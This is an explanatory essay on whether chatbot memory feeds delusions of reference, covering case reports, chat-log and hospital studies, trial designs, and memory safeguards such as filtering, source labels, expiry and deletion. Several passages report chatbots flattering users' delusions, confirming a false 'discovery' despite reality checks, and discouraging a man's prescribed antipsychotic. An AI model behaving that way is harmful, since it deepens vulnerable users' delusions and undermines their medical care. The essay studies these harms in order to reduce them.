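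Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He then came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT told him it was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The man's delusions were grandiose, and the report does not describe him finding messages in unrelated events.

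They had the transcript of only one discussion. The man doesn't ask for flattery in it, but they point out that he may have asked for it in a separate chat. This is a general problem for research on chatbot memory, because the transcript of one conversation can't show what the chatbot carried over from other conversations.

The clearest account of memory itself affecting someone comes from a news report. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* describes James, a technology worker in New York State with no history of psychosis. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT. He thought he had to give it files of their old chats to continue where they had left off. Around June it referred to earlier chats without being prompted, which shocked him. He decided he had to free a sentient being, and spent nearly $1,000 on a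 computer to house it.

James reasoned much like the imaginary user who doesn't consider memory as an explanation. He noticed something real, didn't know about the feature that caused it, and chose a much stranger explanation. But he had considered that an AI might be sentient before the recall surprised him. He also drew a conclusion about what ChatGPT was, rather than seeing a message for himself in unrelated events, so his case illustrates steps 1 and 2 better than step 3.

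James began to doubt his belief when he read about Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who thought he and ChatGPT had found a massive cybersecurity vulnerability. Brooks had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for reality checks, and it kept telling him the discovery was real. Brooks began to doubt it when he asked Google's Gemini instead. Shah and Morrin's patient also gave another model one of his old prompts, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. In both cases the second chatbot presumably had none of the earlier conversations, but it was also a different model, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

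Other published cases also have more than one possible cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so she may have had a physical illness. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) had a substance-induced psychosis at the same time.

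### Did crises begin with the April 2025 update?

Several people blame chatbot memory partly because of when the problems began. One man's wife came to believe that she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He told Dupré that he had phoned another man in the same position, and they realized that both marriages had begun to fall apart after the update of 10 April 2025.

This coincidence is weaker evidence than they thought. They were in touch because their stories were alike, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some marriages like theirs would have begun to fail that spring anyway. Press reports about such crises also began to appear in May and June 2025, and people who were then in the middle of a crisis were especially likely to recognize themselves in them.

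Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, described to Dupré the chatbot's behavior during an obsession that lasted about six months. He had told it about growing up in an abusive religious community. Its replies took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He felt manipulated, and says he has no logical explanation for that "other than the long-term memory". His account is more informative than a date, because memory would be expected to bring back old personal material repeatedly. But he also says he gave the chatbot a great deal of context, and a long conversation could have had the same effect.

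Memory also features in lawsuits against OpenAI. The family of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died by suicide, alleges that GPT-4o stored and used information about him across conversations "in order to create deeper intimacy". Their suit is one of more than 20 individual suits over psychological or physical harm. No court is known to have ruled on the allegation. As Dupré reports it, the complaint concerns intimacy and suicide, not ideas of reference. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, defends its safety efforts, and says its newer models are less sycophantic.

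A second change makes the timing very hard to interpret. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that Altman complained about it, and the company hurried to tone it down. Anyone whose crisis began in May could have been affected by both changes. They came only about two weeks apart, and the Danish man's delusions took about four weeks to form, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two changes even with a daily count of new crises that spring.

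Some crises began too early for the update to have started them. In March, users were already emailing OpenAI executives about strange, revelatory conversations, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, describes a 29-year-old mother who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice that month and came to believe that her true partner was a "guardian" on another plane of reality.

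Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, is a borderline case. In early April she was relying on ChatGPT for her writing projects, and soon she was talking to it for ten hours a day. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that the chatbot told her about a soulmate she had known in 87 previous lives. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that she went to a beach that month for a sunset date and nobody came.

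These cases show that a crisis could begin without the update. They don't rule out an effect of memory, because ChatGPT had been able to save notes since April 2024, and the update may have worsened crises that were already under way. James noticed the new feature about two months after its launch, so the date when a user first saw ChatGPT recall something unprompted would be more useful than the launch date.

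### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest published set of conversations from people in such crises. The set contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, and is essentially the data behind the statistical model of how users and chatbots influence each other. A language model checked every message against 28 codes, such as whether a user shows delusional thinking (15.5% of user messages) or a chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance (37.5% of chatbot messages). On a sample of messages, its labels matched the label chosen by most human annotators 77.9% of the time.

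None of the 28 codes covers ideas of reference or whether a chatbot brought up a stored detail. But Moore and colleagues report from their own reading that three of the 19 users felt watched, which is closer to a delusion of observation than to a delusion of communication.

One code, which is close to ideas of reference, covers chatbots' claims that other people admired or respected the user. Such claims appeared in 3.6% of chatbot messages. For example, one chatbot told a user to expect to be interviewed, monitored "a little", eventually trusted, and then probably recruited. The chatbot didn't need memory to give the user this idea, and the user didn't have to infer it from a glance or a headline.

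Where memory appears in the logs, it is mainly something users tried to create. Participants invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that this had produced "emergent behavior". These users may have had memory turned off, or it may have carried over less than they wanted. In either case, researchers who compare people with and without built-in memory will have to check whether those without it are pasting in a substitute.

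The logs can't show how common any of this is, because Moore and colleagues sought people who felt harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so they are also limited evidence about current models.

### How common the cases are

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients in mental health care, they found 73 who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or about one in 7,700 of all the mental health patients. Another 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things like recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented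 chatbot use.

The real number could be higher, because clinicians can record only what they ask about or hear, and the staff who treated the Danish man barely asked. The percentage would also be much larger if the denominator were only patients with psychosis instead of everyone in mental health care.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI alone. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), co-author Julia Sheffield suggests that people in early psychosis turn to chatbots because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". Her suggestion fits Kapur's account of delusions as explanations. But the result could also arise because early psychosis and heavy chatbot use tend to occur at similar ages.

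Few patients with a first psychotic episode were new to psychiatric care. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues classed 18 as amplifier cases, in which the chatbot worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, the chatbot had become the object of the delusion. They classed only three as catalyst cases, in which the chatbot seemed to bring on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The Danish man would probably belong in this last group.

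Notes on 24 of the 28 patients date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point to that model's sycophancy, but say their design can't establish a cause. The months after the release make up 57% of the period they searched, so an even spread of cases would put about 16 of the 28 in those months. Growth in chatbot use and greater awareness among doctors could account for the eight additional cases. Bergson and colleagues could also count how many cases began after 10 April 2025, although GPT-4o's sycophancy would confound that comparison too.

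Doctors have different impressions of how common these cases are. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis was made worse partly by chatbots, according to Gold. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients that never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Vanderbilt's 28 cases in about 40 months amount to fewer than one a month across a large medical centre. At that rate, many psychiatrists would see none, while someone in a specialized unit might see several.

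OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. Shah and Morrin convert this to about 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues think the estimate agrees with their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013%, but the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's includes everyone whose messages show such signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed, and some people in any group of 800 million are psychotic or manic in a given week. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes only patients described in their notes as having been made worse by a chatbot.

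Buck and Maheux (2026) asked more directly about the beliefs themselves in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Of these, 28% scored above a cut-off for raised psychosis risk, though the cut-off is low and most people above it will never develop a psychotic disorder. In this group, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as paranoid or grandiose thoughts.

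| Evidence | Who or what it covers | Main result | Separate figure for referential beliefs? | Memory use recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users, 391,562 messages | 15.5% of user messages delusional | No, but three users felt watched | No |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 patients | 28 cases (0.013%) | No | No |
| OpenAI's estimate | About 800 million weekly users | 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania | No | No |
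| Buck and Maheux | 952 young adults | 13.3–30.7% of the raised-risk group agreed with each statement | No | No |

### Illness may drive the chatbot use

Becoming ill may lead people to use chatbots more. In Buck and Maheux's survey, young adults at raised risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. But among those who used chatbots, 22% of the at-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. At-risk users were also more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Since everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

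The two groups had sessions of similar length, but 18% of the raised-risk group started six or more conversations on a day when they used a chatbot, compared with 9.5% of the low-risk group. Memory should matter most when people use chatbots this way.

A March 2025 study of ChatGPT users also leaves cause and effect unclear. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to MIT Media Lab. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have talked to ChatGPT more.

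In the Danish case, it is unclear whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. The man uploaded his diary before his family noticed any change, which suggests that the chatbot use came first. But he may already have been falling ill, since asking a chatbot for a psychological assessment based on 200 pages of diary is unusual. The evidence about his sleep is also mixed. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night, but his family remembered him sleeping less on a trip eight weeks before his admission.

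Alternatively, chatbots may provide the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use fit this explanation well, since they apparently needed only to know that the technology existed.

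It fits Ms. A's first episode less well. Pierre and colleagues argue that her chatbot, unlike the television in many ideas of reference, was more than a passive object, because the log shows it encouraging her belief. The Danish log shows the same. But a chatbot can help build a delusion in someone who would have become psychotic that month anyway. To find out whether chatbots cause more people to become ill, researchers need to compare rates of illness, which a collection of cases can't provide. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, hope patients' chat logs will help.

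### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that "AI psychosis" is a misleading name for these cases because it covers too much. One published definition includes any psychiatric symptom that gets worse after intense chatbot use, so it would apply to someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly but knows the worry is excessive. The name also groups cases by what the delusion is about. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment, and the same is true of beliefs about chatbots.

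Cases are hard to count because existing reports can't reliably distinguish between four conditions listed in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*: a psychotic illness that happens to feature AI, a psychosis set off by AI-related stress, a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions, and a strongly held idea that is not psychotic. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, the most frequent outcome was suicidal thoughts or behaviour, not delusions. Jutla and colleagues object to the term "AI-induced psychosis" because it hides vulnerabilities that patients may already have had and attributes too much power and mystique to the software.

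Delusions of reference are missing from the main lists of themes. Reviewers who sorted press reports found beliefs about a spiritual mission, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance with the chatbot, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* adds persecution. Delusions of reference may be uncommon in these cases, or reviewers may have classified them under more dramatic themes. The Danish man, for example, would probably count as grandiose, although he also believed the news was addressing him. Finding out would require rechecking the cases specifically for delusions of reference.

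People can reject the name and still think that chatbots can do harm. Osler is the philosopher who argued that a delusion can extend across a person and a chatbot. She and Nielsen now propose "existential drift", in which a user feels in touch with a shared reality through the chatbot while retreating into a private one. They think this can happen without psychosis or even a delusion, so it wouldn't show up in studies that count only diagnoses.

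### Separating memory from flattery and time

A randomized trial could separate explanations that the cases cannot. Researchers would assign volunteers to a chatbot with memory on or off, and to either the usual model or a less agreeable version. If memory has an effect of its own, ideas of reference should become more common among people with memory on, whichever model they use. If memory matters only because the chatbot recalls users' beliefs and approves of them, the increase should appear only with the more agreeable model.

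Time spent chatting is harder to account for, because people may talk longer to a chatbot that remembers them, and the extra hours could then cause the harm. Comparing only people who spent equal time would hide this effect. A better design would also assign time at random, by giving half of each group a daily limit.

Participants in the trial would report each week whether anything outside the chat had seemed to refer to them. In Heriot-Maitland and colleagues' survey, the weekly rate was 13.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, the trial would need about 500 people using a chatbot with memory and 500 using one without. Showing that an effect of the same size depends on how agreeable the model is would take about four times as many participants. Researchers would have to exclude people with a history of psychosis and withdraw anyone who became unwell, so the trial would measure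 ideas of reference and not illness.

Psychosis itself is too rare for a trial of this size, but a company could study signs of it by giving a new memory feature to randomly chosen users first. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a rise to 0.077% would take about 2.4 million people in each group. OpenAI has enough users for that. To study ideas of reference, the company would also have to count them separately from other signs of psychosis.

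## Safeguards in how memory is stored, used and shown

Companies can change how a chatbot's memory works long before anyone runs a trial like that. Changing what the software stores and passes on could interrupt step 1 of the hypothesis, in which a personal detail turns up in a reply, and step 5, in which a stored belief comes back as confirmation. Showing users where a detail came from could interrupt the steps in between. Researchers have tested remedies on memory benchmarks, but they measured what models wrote, so any benefit to users is an inference.

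### Passing on only relevant memories

If the software gave the model only the memories relevant to a question, the woman with the candle business might never be shown a bee. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two ways of selecting memories, one of which passed on only those similar enough in meaning to the question. With the similarity threshold at 0, models leaked irrelevant details in 50% of the leakage samples and failed 88% of the sycophancy samples. At 0.6, the strictest setting, these rates fell to 0% and 14%. But models also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the samples that needed them, up from 20% at a threshold of 0.

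At that setting, memory is almost switched off. Part of the problem is that similarity in meaning poorly predicts whether a memory will be useful. A gluten allergy matters to someone planning a picnic, although the words "allergy" and "picnic" have little in common. Conversely, a chatbot doesn't need to know that a user's father keeps bees to suggest a name for her candle shop, even though bees and candles are closely related.

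The other method used a second language model to decide which memories were relevant. Average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%, a much smaller drawback. Grok 4.1 Fast improved the most, from 74% leakage to 38%. Sycophancy hardly changed, however, and still ranged from 48% to 98% across models.

This is probably because a stored belief is often about the same subject as the question. When the woman asks whether to sell her father's smoker, a note that she thinks he communicates through bees is relevant by any ordinary standard. So a relevance filter could make step 1 less frequent but have almost no effect on step 5.

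### Telling the model how to use them

A developer can also give the model every memory, along with an instruction on how to use them. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several such instructions on five models, with 50 samples of each kind. A permissive instruction was to personalize every reply, and a restrictive one was to ignore all memories unless the model couldn't answer correctly without them. Each reduced one kind of failure and increased the other.

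An instruction produced by an automatic method called GEPA gave a better balance. A language model read 20 sample replies of each kind, with the grader's reasons for each score, and wrote an instruction meant to lower all the failure rates. Under this instruction, the chatbot must sort memories into those that are directly relevant, those that should affect only its tone, and those it should ignore, and it must not treat the user's beliefs as facts. Its examples include an acceptable reply, which suggests restaurants that suit a user's diet, and an unacceptable one, which recommends decorating a lodge with mounted animals because the user considers taxidermy honourable.

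The restrictive instruction also told models never to mention beliefs or opinions from memory, but it kept out useful details too. The tuned instruction lets the chatbot use a constraint, such as a diet, without treating an opinion as a fact, which is the distinction that matters for step 5. A chatbot following this instruction could use the woman's location in Leeds to find a buyer for the smoker, but couldn't treat her father's signs as a reason to keep it.

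Claude Opus 4.5 wrote another instruction after seeing the grading criteria. The instruction did well on leakage but struck a worse balance on sycophancy. One of its rules seems to apply directly to the bee in the business name. Under that rule, the question determines what is relevant, "not plausible semantic connections you can construct".

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most of the improvement from both instructions. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that instructions alone are not enough. They suggest training models to ignore unhelpful memories and not storing unsuitable ones.

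A general warning can also make a model less accurate on some tasks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When a memory conflicted with evidence, accuracy rose by 31.6 points if the model had the full past dialogue and by 9.8 points with the memory system A-Mem. But accuracy on questions that called for personalization fell by 13 to 21 points. Averaged over all five tasks, the three memory systems they tested with this warning did slightly worse than without it.

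### Storing the correction with the belief

In the MIST experiments, the memory system Mem0 tended to store what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they warned the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions and told it to judge the question as a neutral observer. Second, they had Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's. Third, they replaced Mem0's statements with a short prose summary of the conversation that recorded who had said what.

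The table shows how often models gave in to the user's view. The last column shows whether the remedy damages ordinary recall, measured by accuracy on 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten very long dialogues.

| What the model received | Gave in on moral dilemmas | Gave in on science and medicine | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual statements | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| The same, with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
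| Statements drawn from both speakers | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes that memory systems normally keep, so extra text doesn't explain their advantage. In a separate test, longer summaries were not consistently better than shorter ones. A note's content seems to matter more than its length. However, 12.8% is still about twice the 6.1% rate that Bensal and colleagues measured when the model could read the whole conversation.

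Bensal and colleagues don't recommend using either of the two better remedies as they stand. They had relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would process them. Mem0 then often recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. In the woman's case, it might store that she both believes in the signs and thinks they are coincidences, attributing the chatbot's doubt to her. The summaries could not incorporate later changes, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to accumulate contradictions over time. They tested the remedies only on Mem0.

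A bigger problem for people with delusions is that the chatbot may not have corrected them, and storing both sides of a conversation protects a user only if the chatbot's replies were sensible. The starting rate of 41.0% comes from conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant, but ChatGPT praised the Danish man's ideas about the Herd. A faithful summary of his conversations would have stored that praise and given it back to him later.

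A good note about the woman might read: "In October, user wondered whether bees were signs from her father. Chatbot suggested coincidence, and she partly agreed." This includes the date, whose idea it was, and her doubt. It's longer than Mem0's usual one-line statement, but the added length is minor.

### Showing where a detail came from

A label such as "You told me this on 3 May" would work differently, because it should remind users of the chatbot's memory when they need an explanation. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a sceptical user who saw a private detail mentioned twice became almost certain that it was a message meant for her if she didn't think of memory. If she did, she put the probability at 0.002.

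It could also prevent double counting. If the business name, the slogan and the colour scheme all carry the same date, the woman can see that three apparent signs come from one remark.

Even experts can overlook memory as an explanation for a chatbot's answer. The programmer Simon Willison, who knew a great deal about how ChatGPT worked, gave it an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location. He then realized that it could have got his location, Half Moon Bay, from his previous chats, and he had to repeat the experiment.

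Labelling a remembered detail with the reason it was used may help more than labelling it with a date, because a date doesn't explain why the chatbot mentioned that detail and not another. In the earlier table, a user who knew about the memory still reached a belief of 0.95 in a message after four mentions, because she thought her father was ten times more likely than software to choose bees. Suppose the label adds "used because you asked about candles". She might now put the chance of the software choosing bees at 0.4 instead of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for her father. Each mention then multiplies the odds of a message by 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25, and after four mentions her belief is about 0.005.

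Software can accurately explain why it used a memory only if it has a record of the reason. When it selects memories by similarity, it can report which words in the question matched. When the model receives a whole block of memories and uses one, there may be no such record. An explanation the model generates afterwards could be wrong.

All three of the largest chatbots now show some sources. In January 2026, ChatGPT began listing the past chats it had used, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026). On 5 May, it started introducing "memory sources" on all its consumer plans, according to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). Both changes came after June 2025, when James, the technology worker, was shocked that ChatGPT brought up old chats unprompted.

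When Claude searches a user's old chats, it links to the original conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The list of topics in its memory is separate, and users can read it in the settings. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that when Gemini uses personal data, it "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and advises users to ask if it doesn't.

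### When a label is missing or alarming

Labelling most replies that use a memory could make the unlabelled ones more misleading. OpenAI warns that its list of sources may be incomplete. If nine in ten replies that use a memory carry a label, and the woman has come to rely on this, she would expect a reply about bees that came from memory to lack a label only one time in ten, whereas a message from her father would not need one. One unlabelled reply about bees would raise the probability she gives to a message from him from 0.001 to about 0.02, and two would raise it to 0.17 if she treats the missing labels as independent. They may not be, since a single fault could cause both.

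Gemini may also occasionally show its "Your saved info" label by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Most people would ignore this, but someone who suspects tampering could take it as proof of it. A company that can't label every recalled detail should at least say so beside the label, where users will see it, as well as on a help page.

An accurate label might still alarm some people. "You told me this on 3 May" reassures a user who is wondering how the chatbot knew, but a user who believes they are being watched may see it as an extract from a file about them. Three of the 19 users in the donated chat logs felt watched. A user could also read a personal meaning into the date if, for example, 3 May were their father's birthday.

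An experiment on labels should ask people separately whether they feel addressed and whether they feel watched, because a label could reduce one feeling and increase the other. It should include people with mild paranoia, and leave the label off some replies to see whether participants find its absence suspicious. Wording may matter too. A label such as "From your chat about the eulogy" explains as much as a date does and sounds less like surveillance, although the reminder could be painful for a user who is choosing a name for a shop.

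### Letting memories expire

The longer a chatbot keeps a remark, the more likely the user is to have forgotten making it. An expiry date would therefore remove some of the details most likely to seem uncanny. If memories lapsed after 90 days, the woman's March remark about the bees would have been deleted by October. But the software stored her belief in the signs only three weeks before she asked about the smoker, so that memory would remain, and she would renew it whenever she mentioned a new sign. Expiry seems better suited to step 1 than to step 5.

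It could help people who have recovered, though. If someone stopped believing in the signs in spring and no longer talks about them, the chatbot wouldn't bring them up again in autumn.

Systems without reliable forgetting get worse as the conversation history grows. Uddin and colleagues scored six memory systems on how well they used current information, then deducted points for using information that the user had changed or withdrawn. On a scale with a maximum of 300, the average deduction rose from 18 points after a week of simulated conversations to 29 after three months. They also examined 25 bad recommendations by the system that was best at recommending, and found that 16 were caused by an outdated memory it should have discarded.

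If memories lapsed after 90 days, useful facts that still matter, such as an allergy, would lapse too. A company could keep practical constraints indefinitely and let memories about grief, relationships or beliefs lapse unless the user chose to keep them, but the software would have to sort them correctly.

The companies' products fall short of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT rewrites a planned trip as a past one but keeps it in memory. Claude deletes entries that haven't been updated within a retention period, with some exceptions, but only if the user's organization has set one. A person using Claude at home would have to delete entries themselves.

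### Keeping some beliefs out of memory

Claude comes closest to leaving sensitive beliefs out of memory. By default, it does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs, politics or ethnicity, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can choose to include these topics, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves something sensitive. If they opt out again, Claude removes what it saved. Claude does not store some information, such as criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. OpenAI, by contrast, tells users that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it.

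Anthropic's list would probably do little about step 1. "User's father kept bees" isn't a sensitive fact, and Claude remembers the people in a user's life. The list might cover the belief that the father is sending signs, if the software counted that belief as religious. Whether the list would cover the Danish man's belief that politicians were calling on him through the news is less clear, because that belief is about politicians but isn't a political opinion in the usual sense.

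A rule written for this purpose would exclude, whatever the topic, any belief that an unrelated event carries a hidden message for the user or that someone is secretly watching them. It would interrupt step 5 at the point where the loop begins. Recognizing such beliefs could be hard. Bensal and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, from stored statements, whether memory would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model performed so poorly in most tests that they gave up on the idea of a learned filter. But their statements were ordinary misconceptions, such as mistaken views about nappies, and a belief like "the news is speaking to me" may be easier to spot.

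Such a filter would also catch people who aren't ill. For example, a chatbot would remember the coursework of the students in Qatar who took a chance post as comfort from God, but would leave out their faith. A clinician can ask whether others in a person's culture share a belief, while software has only the text. It would therefore be better for the filter to leave the belief out of memory without comment than to tell users that they may be unwell. Religious users would lose little, since they could mention their faith again whenever it mattered.

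Even if a belief is left out of memory, Claude can still find it in the old conversation when the user asks about it, unless that chat was incognito. This matters less for ideas of reference, because a user who asks for an old conversation knows why it has come back.

### Choosing memory and switching it off

People who turn memory on themselves know that it exists. By the earlier calculation, even a 1% prior probability that the chatbot has a memory keeps the probability they assign to a message below about 0.09. Opt-in memory would therefore help with step 3 and expose fewer people to step 1. However, many people who would benefit from memory would never find the setting.

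Companies differ on whether these features are on by default. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* quotes Google as saying that the connection between Gemini and a user's other apps is off until the user turns it on, though the title suggests that users may be asked more than once. Claude's memory is on by default for people with individual plans and in most organizations created since 31 October 2026. Members of older organizations have to turn it on themselves.

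Making memory opt-in protects users only while they remember that they turned it on. It may also select the wrong people, since those who most want a chatbot to know them are likely to accept. Some users in the donated logs worked hard to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, and a setting that is off by default wouldn't have stopped them.

Users can also avoid memory for one conversation. When OpenAI launched temporary chats in ChatGPT, it announced that they didn't use memory. That changed in late August 2026, according to the release notes cited by Notebookcheck (2026). Before starting a temporary chat, users now choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized", and a chat they save later can still add to memory (OpenAI, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*).

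The change can mislead users in a new way, because "temporary" no longer indicates what the chatbot knows, only how long the conversation lasts. Someone who remembers the old rule might open a temporary chat to test whether the chatbot really knows them. If they leave personalization on and a private detail appears, they may wrongly think they have ruled out memory as the source.

An unpersonalized reply offers a useful comparison. Gemini provides the most direct way to get one, a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates the same reply without the user's data, according to Google's help page from March 2026. If the bees are missing from the new reply, the woman has some evidence that they came from her stored details.

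Each comparison is only weak evidence. Suppose that one unpersonalized reply in ten would mention bees anyway, because they suit a candle business, and that her father would mention them half the time. A reply without bees has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, so five in a row would lower a belief of 0.33 to about 0.03. But there is a 41% chance that at least one of five unpersonalized replies will mention bees. If she ignores the others, that one reply has a ratio of 5 and raises her belief from 0.33 to about 0.71. People who are already looking for signs should probably not run this test alone.

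### Deleting a detail

Deleting a detail could completely interrupt steps 1 and 5 for that detail, but in all three chatbots this can take more than deleting a conversation. The table summarizes deletion and the other main controls, as the companies describe them.

| Control | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a recalled detail | "Sources" under the reply, possibly incomplete | Links to old chats it has searched | Tries to name or explain its sources |
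| One chat without memory | Unpersonalized temporary chat | Memory switch before the first message, or an incognito chat | Personalization switch, which also works during a chat |
| Removing a detail | Delete the memory, the chat and any other source | Delete the memory entry as well as the chat | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that contains it |

Even after a user deletes a detail, it may come up again for a while. OpenAI says deletions can take time to reach every part of the system. Google warns that when someone deletes an email or photo, Gemini may not reflect the change until days later. These delays may be technically trivial, but a detail that returns after deletion is especially hard to explain. Companies could reduce the problem by showing a message such as "This may still appear until Friday".

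People rarely choose to delete a memory they believe is true and important, so deletion is most useful before someone is convinced of a delusion or after they have recovered. After recovery, resetting Claude's whole memory may be easier than finding every reference to the delusion, though it also removes everything useful. Parents can manage some of the memory settings for teenagers with a linked ChatGPT account. An adult's family has no such control, and giving them it would be a serious intrusion.

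Most of these controls look like privacy measures. Anthropic's sensitive topics, for example, overlap with the data that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection, such as health, religion and political opinions. The fact that a company offers a memory control doesn't show whether that regulation or any other law requires it, and neither does where a feature is available. Google excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from Personal Intelligence but does not say why. A rule meant to prevent ideas of reference would also have to cover harmless facts, such as a father's beekeeping, which a list of sensitive topics leaves out.

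## Safeguards in how a chatbot answers and how people at risk are supported

Changes to memory may make uncanny replies rarer, but people will still ask chatbots about coincidences. The woman who saw a bee on a van may well put her question to the chatbot that suggested the bee in her business name, and its answer could weaken or strengthen her belief.

### Answering "is this a sign meant for me?"

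A good answer would acknowledge how she feels, decline to confirm that the van carried a message, offer ordinary explanations and suggest someone she could talk to. One of the explanations should be the chatbot's own memory, which she may not have thought of.

Suppose she writes, "First you put a bee in my business name, and now there's one on a van outside. Is my dad trying to tell me something?" The chatbot might answer: "I can see why that shook you. I can't confirm that it's a message from him, and I think there's a more ordinary explanation. In March you told me he kept bees, and I used that when you asked about candles. After that, a bee on a van would be hard to miss. You've also said you're sleeping badly, which can make things like this feel much stronger. Who could you talk to about it today?"

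She replies that today is his birthday, so it can't be chance. The chatbot might write, "I understand why the date makes it harder, but it doesn't change what I think about the van. Could you ring your sister tonight? If this keeps building up, or you still can't sleep, please see your doctor this week."

The chatbot keeps to its first answer and gives her no new arguments to dispute. It doesn't tell her that she is ill, because it can't know that. It also doesn't argue about whether the dead can send signs, since many healthy people believe they can. But the sentence about March has to be true. If the software has no record of why the bee appeared, the chatbot should write only that the name may have come from something she told it earlier.

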